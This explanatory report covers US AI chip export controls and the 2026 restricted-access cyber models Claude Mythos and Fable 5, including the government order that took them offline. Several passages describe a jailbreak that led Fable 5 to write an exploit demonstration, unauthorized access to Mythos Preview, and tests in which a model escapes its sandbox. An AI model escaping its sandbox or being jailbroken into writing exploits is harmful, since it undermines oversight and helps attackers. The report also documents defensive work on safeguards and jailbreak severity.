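A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training algorithm does about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and only these "active" parameters count. A model with one trillion active parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens therefore takes

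6 × 10¹² × 16.7 × 10¹² ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

Gomes puts the threshold at roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time. Training runs at perhaps 40 percent of a chip's top speed, so an H200 contributes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 H200s, about as many as several Chinese companies received in 2026, would take about 290 days to reach the threshold. The 50,000 chips in a middle-group country's allocation would take two months if one developer had them all.

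DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, shows how much a developer could do with less computation. DeepSeek reports that the model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed close to GPT-4o on many benchmarks. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule.

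### Why a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure was that better algorithms halve the requirement about every eight months. If that holds, an ability that took exactly 10²⁶ operations when BIS published the framework gets cheaper as follows:

| Date | Operations for the same ability | Time on 10,000 H200s |
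|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10²⁶ | 290 days |
| September 2025 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 146 days |
| May 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 73 days |
| January 2027 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 37 days |

The framework would have let most foreign buyers acquire 1,700 chips each year without a license. By January 2027 a developer could use that many chips for about seven months to train a model with the abilities that worried BIS in 2025. Its training compute would be an eighth of the threshold. The halving time is an average across many kinds of progress, and the compute needed for some abilities surely falls more slowly than for others. But even with a halving time of 16 months, the compute required would have fallen by almost two-thirds over the same period.

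The framework had no built-in way to lower its threshold to match this decline. The note about open models could only raise the effective threshold. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability if they appeared, and officials could have amended the rule to lower the threshold. But they would have had to do so every year or so, and each cut would have covered more ordinary commercial models.

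Better algorithms also spread AI capability. They travel through published papers, job changes and open-weight models, so no controlled item has to cross a border. Chip controls slow this a little because people need chips to test ideas, but the controls can't stop it.

Chips still matter, because American developers can use the same algorithms and get more out of them with more chips. In Toner's terms, efficiency undermines controls on fixed-capability targets, but it does much less to close the gap at the frontier between a developer with 10,000 chips and one with 300,000. BIS's framework tried to cover both kinds of target with one number, and it was better suited to the frontier.

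### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers can also get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that the true number is largely unknown, but the median is several times the number of H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly received legally by November 2026.

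The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China and that it also supplies Chinese companies with computing from data centers in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. These suspicions don't establish how many chips crossed the border.

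Renting was simpler because it didn't require breaking the law. If a Malaysian company owned the chips and they stayed in Malaysia, a Chinese developer could train a model on them over the internet and download the weights. The Diffusion framework was meant to limit this. Buyers in allied countries who used its main license exception had to certify that they would not rent companies from outside the allied group enough computing to train a 4E091 model. That promise lapsed when BIS stopped enforcing the framework.

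BIS addressed the problem again on November 16, 2026, with a rule that took effect immediately. Overseas data centers that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users, and Johnson reports that they must also check whether anyone in a country of concern owns or controls a customer. Exporters now need licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such gaps for years.

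The amount of computing Chinese companies rent this way is unclear. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out that BIS gave no figure when it announced the rule. The size of the loophole is therefore hard to estimate, and it will be hard to tell whether the rule has closed it.

### Did the chip controls slow China or spur substitutes?

The case that the controls slowed China rests mainly on what Chinese companies say and do. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's computing, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to next-generation research. Executives have reasons to complain about a shortage, since it excuses disappointing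 results. But their companies also rent computing in Southeast Asia, and buyers in China pay smugglers for chips, neither of which would be worth the trouble if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as American ones.

The legal supply was also small. A company with 10,000 H200s had about a thirtieth of the cluster that BIS expected a frontier developer to use by the end of 2026. The full gap could be different, because this comparison leaves out Chinese-made chips, older Nvidia chips, and smuggled or rented chips, and relies on a projection from early 2025. Chinese companies have built good models, but the controls may still have held them back. Measuring that effect would require comparing their models with the ones they would have built with all the chips they wanted, which nobody can observe.

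People who think the controls backfired point to the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Beijing was refusing chips that Chinese companies badly wanted, and Reuters reports that it did so to reduce its dependence on American technology. This gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the revenue to improve their products. James concluded in August 2026 that the H200 had come too late for Nvidia because domestic chips were already taking over. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, had warned for years about giving up China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a disservice to our country". Huang had an obvious interest in selling chips, but something similar happened when Brokat won over German banks that could not get American browsers with strong encryption. If Chinese companies rewrite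 their software for domestic chips, the United States will lose sales and the leverage it has from being able to withhold chips.

The two cases are compatible, since a chip shortage can hold developers back this year and lead to investment in a rival chip industry over the next ten. For the period up to 2026, the evidence for a slowdown seems stronger, though it doesn't show how many months of delay the controls have caused. China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, with a national investment fund that dates from 2014, so the controls aren't the only cause of that effort. They also cover the factory equipment and memory that Chinese chipmakers need, which holds back domestic substitutes.

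The H200 sales partly tested Huang's alternative, which was to keep China buying American chips. Washington offered a chip far better than any it had allowed before, and Beijing let in only a small part of the available supply. Huang's supporters can reply that the offer came three years too late, but if so, lifting the controls now would not bring the market back.

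## Project Glasswing and the developers' own approval lists

Chip controls don't restrict who may use a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic judged one of its models too good at breaking into software to sell to the public. It offered the model only as a hosted service, directly and through the big cloud companies, and chose the customers itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

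The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

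One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The programs' maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

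Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and admitted over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

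On June 2 the list grew by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on any one of most of the new organizations could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

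In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, alongside Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against cyber misuse. The results up to early June come mostly from Mythos Preview, while later totals combine results from several models.

### OpenAI's verified access

OpenAI invited applications instead of picking institutions. In April it added levels to its Trusted Access for Cyber program. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts the program with Anthropic's much shorter list. People who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. CyberScoop reported that its successor, Daybreak, combined OpenAI's models with tools for finding and fixing flaws.

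Since August, Daybreak has had two levels of special access, Blue and Red. Applicants may have to describe their organization, its security skills and the work they plan to do. Individuals must also pass an identity check and, since September, log in with a physical security key. Approved users may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and can't resell their access.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports what each access level initially unlocked. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model, completed 1.5 percent with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which required Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue turned off the filters around Sol, which had been blocking some legitimate defensive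 work, but OpenAI had also trained Sol itself to refuse the riskiest requests.

The Red model refused less often than the ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was not always more capable. Red did better at turning known flaws into exploits, while Sol scored higher on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. Much of the ability was therefore already in Sol, behind its safeguards, and a jailbreak could give an unapproved user some of the capabilities meant only for approved users of Red.

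### The argument for a head start

Both companies justify their lists in roughly the same way. They argue that other developers will soon have models as good at hacking, and that some may release them without safeguards. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. If everyone received one on the same day, attackers could exploit the first usable flaw they found, while defenders would still have to write a fix and persuade people to install it. Early access lets defenders fix flaws before attackers can use a similar model to look for them. Relatively few organizations maintain the software that everyone else depends on, so a short list could protect billions of people who never use the model.

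Anthropic also expects the danger to be temporary. Once developers routinely use such models to check code before releasing it, new software should have far fewer flaws.

The argument depends first on whether defenders can confirm each flaw, report it, write a fix and get it installed before attackers have a comparable tool. Security researchers conventionally give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic announced Fable 5 nine weeks after it launched Glasswing, so if the public model's safeguards had failed immediately, the head start could have been shorter than 90 days.

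This approach also assumes that a developer can recognize a defender. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, does much the same work as a criminal. The developer can check the tester's identity, employer and contracts, but these are only indirect evidence of what the tester will do with the model. Even a well-meaning defender is of limited use if nobody has time to fix the flaws the model finds.

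The unrepaired flaws have to be kept secret, as does the model. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw in the meantime. But someone else can still discover the same flaw. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 cases in which a flaw had already been fixed by the time Anthropic reported it. Attackers could make the same discoveries while reports are waiting to be handled.

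### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The partners' own results are large but hard to check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of May 22 says they found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. In October Anthropic raised the partners' total to at least 129,000 verified flaws for April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

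Outsiders mostly don't know how many of these flaws the partners have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the early figures. He complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details.

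Anthropic does publish a running count for open-source software. A message on the mailing list of Openwall (2026), a security project, preserves the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones on its disclosure dashboard:

| Date | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Reported but unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, while the backlog tripled. Over this period, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if the reports stopped. The real backlog is probably smaller, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review and some will be false alarms. However, "patched" here means only that the maintainer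 has released a fix, which users may not have installed.

Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported by then. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which was available to the public. Anthropic says this is because these customers didn't have to go through volunteers. Their use of a public model also means that much useful repair work didn't need a restricted one, although Mythos Preview could find subtler flaws.

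VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data and employs Garrity, gives a much bleaker count. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, with only 15 of those fixes added since early September. Poireault (2026) repeated the figure of 217 for the trade press in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. But the 37,966 findings are candidates that Claude produced before anyone checked them, and the 217 fixes are those marked in Anthropic's public ledger. The dashboard total, which Garrity had put at 421 in September, rose by 208 over the same two months. Garrity blames such mismatches on careless record-keeping, but they may also arise because Anthropic keeps details out of the ledger until the time for private repairs has run out.

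VulnCheck also treats a sudden rise in duplicates, from two to over 1,600, as a sign that other people found the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as two of the company's own findings that turned out to be the same bug, so the duplicates don't show that anyone else found the flaws.

The criticism of the findings' quality is stronger. Outside firms confirmed that 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed were real, but that figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service. They accepted six,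 all as low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

So the head start has worked best at organizations that own their code and employ people to fix it. Repairs to open-source software look far too slow for a lead of 6 to 12 months, though the most important flaws may be getting attention first.

### Attacks, and a leak on launch day

By November VulnCheck had linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Attackers had exploited two of them, one in Ghost, a publishing system, and the other in Rejetto HTTP File Server. Neither case by itself shows that attackers acted before a fix was available, because VulnCheck's tally also counts attacks on people who hadn't installed the fix.

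VulnCheck considers the low number a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It might equally mean that the repairs came in time. The number also covers only flaws that are already public, so it would not include any that an attacker has secretly found among the thousands still awaiting repair.

A handful of people in a private online chat began using Mythos Preview without approval on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They reportedly used it continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when the story appeared two weeks later. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). It does not seem to have published its findings.

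The group reportedly had access to a hosted service, not a copy of the weights, so the leak was less serious than the theft in the earlier worked example. It still undermines the assumption about secrecy. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that a leak became more likely with each new member. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but the incident is weak evidence for that.

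### The defenders left off the list

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies' new power to help decide which defenders get the best tools. All 11 launch partners were American. Lindner expected AI-assisted attacks to hurt smaller companies most, because they would struggle to keep up. Few of them could hope to join a list of organizations whose failure would affect 100 million people, and the same goes for a town council or a hospital outside the United States. Anthropic more or less conceded this in June, when it said that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It had approved about 200 organizations at the time.

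Its first answer is that the people left out still benefit from repairs made by others. For example, a small hospital is safer when Microsoft fixes Windows. This works for widely used software if the hospital installs the update, but it does little to protect a booking system that a local contractor wrote only for that hospital.

The second answer is to share the model's results without giving users direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users prompt a model directly. From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products, and set up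 a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source security. OpenAI has a similar partner program, in which companies such as Accenture bring its models to their own customers.

Partner products reach far more defenders than the original list did, and give attackers less to work with than open access to the model would. They still carry some risk, because a precise description of a flaw helps anyone attack other copies of the same code. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by restricting scans to code the customer owns. Foreign organizations have a further worry, because their access still depends on American companies and, increasingly, on the US government.

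### How access works in late 2026

On October 6 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top level of a broader scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels, all of which include Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new model finds vulnerabilities better than its predecessor and, in controlled tests, escapes its isolated environment less often.

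| Level | Who may apply | What they must show | What they may do or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business registration; secure logins for organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of real testing work, such as certified staff or past reports; background checks | Authorized break-in tests and exploit development |
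| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test critical systems, and why Red Team access is not enough | Tests of systems such as power grids and flight software |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity and planned defensive work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | A closer fit between the organization and advanced testing | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-5.6 Cyber |

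A freelance bug hunter with a paid subscription and a passport can therefore apply to use a stronger model than the one Anthropic reserved for about 50 organizations in April, and should hear back in two days. The bug hunter gets much more limited access than a Red Team member. The Hacker News cites a test on another model, Claude Opus 5.5, in which the safeguards blocked all 50 simulated attack tasks for ordinary users and 46 at the Defense level. At the Red Team level they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards.

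A small testing firm without industry accreditation can also qualify for Red Team access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. These requirements are fairly easy for an established business to meet, but harder for a volunteer or a new company. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized level together with the US government and sets no target for how long the review takes.

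OpenAI has become stricter with its newest models. Anyone with Blue access gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra, organizations without Red access get the same safeguards as the public. GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialized model, requires a further, separate approval.

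## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic drew up its first list of approved customers itself. In June 2026 the US government took over the decision about who could have access for 18 days, using export rules it had previously applied to AI chips. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, calls this the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

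### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts at distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards from Mythos 5 and offered it only to Project Glasswing's partners.

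Only those safeguards distinguished the product anyone could buy from the one Anthropic kept for vetted defenders. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short first test. Anthropic said at launch that it probably could not rule out such jailbreaks. It hoped to make them so slow and expensive that it would notice attackers before they did much harm, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help with this.

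It also set the classifiers to err on the side of blocking, so they caught some harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average.

### The letter and the shutdown

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to one account that Nolan cites, the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision.

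Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter and took effect at once. Its main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, required Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any foreign person anywhere. If using a model over the internet counts as an export, that wording covers Americans abroad as well as foreign persons in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick also threatened criminal charges.

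A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had not heard about a national security threat before then. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. Both accounts could be true if officials spent those hours describing a fault in the safeguards without calling it a national security threat.

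Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

### The exemption and the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and daily talks followed. On June 18, members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department to ask about what looked to them like a significant new use of export controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

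On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that the department had looked at "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a model would end up with someone else. The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Because the letter did not mention Fable 5, taken literally it still barred these foreign employees from using that model, even though Fable 5 has cybersecurity safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks.

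The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes continuing talks with the government about extending Mythos 5 access to the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. Officials therefore still had a say in who got Mythos 5 after lifting the legal controls.

| | June 12 to 25 | June 26 to 30 | From July 1 |
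|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: all customers | Off | Off | On |
| Mythos 5: listed US institutions | Off | On, foreign employees included | On |
| Mythos 5: other Glasswing partners | Off | Off | Subject to talks with the government |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Neither model | Mythos 5 only | Both models |

Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement for the successor models. It put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

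### What set off the order

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Nobody disputes that this happened, but people disagree about how serious it was.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's version on X. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

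Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It tested other models on the same material and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these tests are accurate, a Chinese intelligence agency could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

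Anthropic ran this comparison itself and had a strong interest in that result. It also covers only what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to produce, and a more determined attacker might have got further with the same method. Anthropic believes the method gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. Some outsiders have seen the evidence. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that Anthropic privately shared the research paper with Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty program and signed an open letter against the order.

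Albergotti (2026) gave a different explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One anonymous source said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti did not identify the group or explain how it gained access or how the White House found out. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Nolan writes in a summary that the group used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's report doesn't contain that detail.

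Two weeks later, Semafor reported instead that officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That would be a complaint about which partners Anthropic approved, and it would apply even if no one had broken in.

The jailbreak and the Chinese links raised concerns about different products. A way around Fable 5's safeguards doesn't justify taking Mythos 5 from approved defenders, who were already working without the cybersecurity safeguards. Nor should the public lose Fable 5 because Glasswing had an unsuitable partner. The order covered both models, so officials may have had both concerns, or they may have wanted to stop everything built on the same underlying model while they worked out what had happened.

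Many people suspected that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused contract terms allowing its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official told Axios that the government left other companies' models alone because none had reached the level of Mythos. That reason is coherent, but it depends on what the model could do if its safeguards failed completely. Anthropic's defense depends on what Amazon's researchers actually got the model to do, and much of the dispute is about which of these a government should judge.

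### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the old safeguards, which were supposedly weak enough to make the order necessary, although they may have formed that opinion after June 12.

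Anthropic also promised to give designated government bodies early access to future models that substantially advance abilities that matter to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its threat reports with them before publication, and supply staff and computing for joint research. Some of these promises formalized existing work, since Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years.

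With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

- **Capability gain.** How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
- **Breadth.** How many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization.** How much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
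- **Discoverability.** How easily someone else could find or obtain the method.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. A shared scale would have given the two sides in June something more specific to argue about than whether the bypass was a cyber weapon. It would not have settled the argument, because they would still have had to agree on the scores.

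### The legal theory

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. Either might be enough, but both depend on whether the models are items covered by export law and whether using them over the internet counts as exporting them.

Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the export rules, deals with emerging technologies essential to national security. It lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls, for example by informing a person that an export needs a license. The June letter seems to fit that example, but in the text that FindLaw reproduces, the power applies to technology that the government has identified through a separate process, which must include a notice and comment period. Commerce can't have completed that process for these two models in the three days after their release, so it would have to argue that an earlier, broader identification covered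 them, or that interim controls may come before identification.

Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for such a finding. But Lutnick used a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries to restrict every foreign person, including Canadians, and Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. Commerce could reply that these users can easily reach a hosted model through a front company or a borrowed account in a friendly country. That is true, but they could do so just as easily through one in the United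 States.

It is unclear whether the models count as items under the EAR. The EAR covers "technology", which it defines as information required for developing, producing or using some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that other item. The Diffusion framework, which BIS had stopped enforcing, had classified model weights but not the running model. According to Mayer Brown, this would be the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Anthropic might also have tried to use an exemption for widely disseminated software, though that seems to fit a program anyone can copy better than a service whose weights stay on the company's servers.

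The claim about access is the weakest part. A foreign customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a "release" because it reveals nothing. The risk of distillation doesn't change this much, because a customer who could in theory collect enough answers to train a copy still has only potential access, and most never try.

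The deemed-export rule probably could apply to Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights, even if the rest of the theory fails, because they do receive the technology. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for these employees, whose help Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

Other laws fit no better. The sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers some cloud services, and the Treasury has used it that way against Russia. But it bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could have taken the narrower option of writing a proper rule, describing the technical characteristics that worried it and publishing them under 0Y521, a temporary classification for items not yet on the control list. That rule would have applied to every developer and made clear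 what was controlled.

### Three advisory opinions and a pending bill

BIS had answered similar questions about cloud computing three times, and each time it had left the cloud provider largely alone.

In October 2008 a company asked whether renting out computing power over the internet was subject to the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered the following January that it was not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality. But sending controlled software or technical instructions to a customer would still be an export, and a provider could not knowingly help certain countries with missiles, or any country with chemical or biological weapons.

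Under the 2011 opinion, a cloud provider was not making deemed exports to foreign technicians on its staff who might come across customers' controlled data, as Nixon Peabody (2011) explains. The law firm also notes that these early opinions put the burden of compliance on cloud customers, not providers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closest to the case of an AI model. It covers finished software that foreigners use on an American server without downloading it. BIS found that this involved no export of software, even when the program was controlled encryption software and the user was a foreign government. Learn Export Compliance's *What happens in the cloud stays in the cloud* treated the opinion as the last piece of guidance companies needed to sell hosted software abroad without a license.

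These opinions are good evidence of what BIS used to think, but they don't fully settle the question. They are letters about particular facts, and the 2009 one warns that different facts may lead to different obligations. The customers in 2009 rented computing power to run their own programs, whereas Anthropic's customers rely on the model's skill to answer their questions. Commerce's best argument probably rests on a remark in the 2014 opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context". If Mythos 5 writes a working exploit for someone abroad, the exploit might be controlled technology even though the model stays where it is. On that theory the department could restrict particular answers, but it could not so easily ban all of them, including harmless ones such as help with a spreadsheet.

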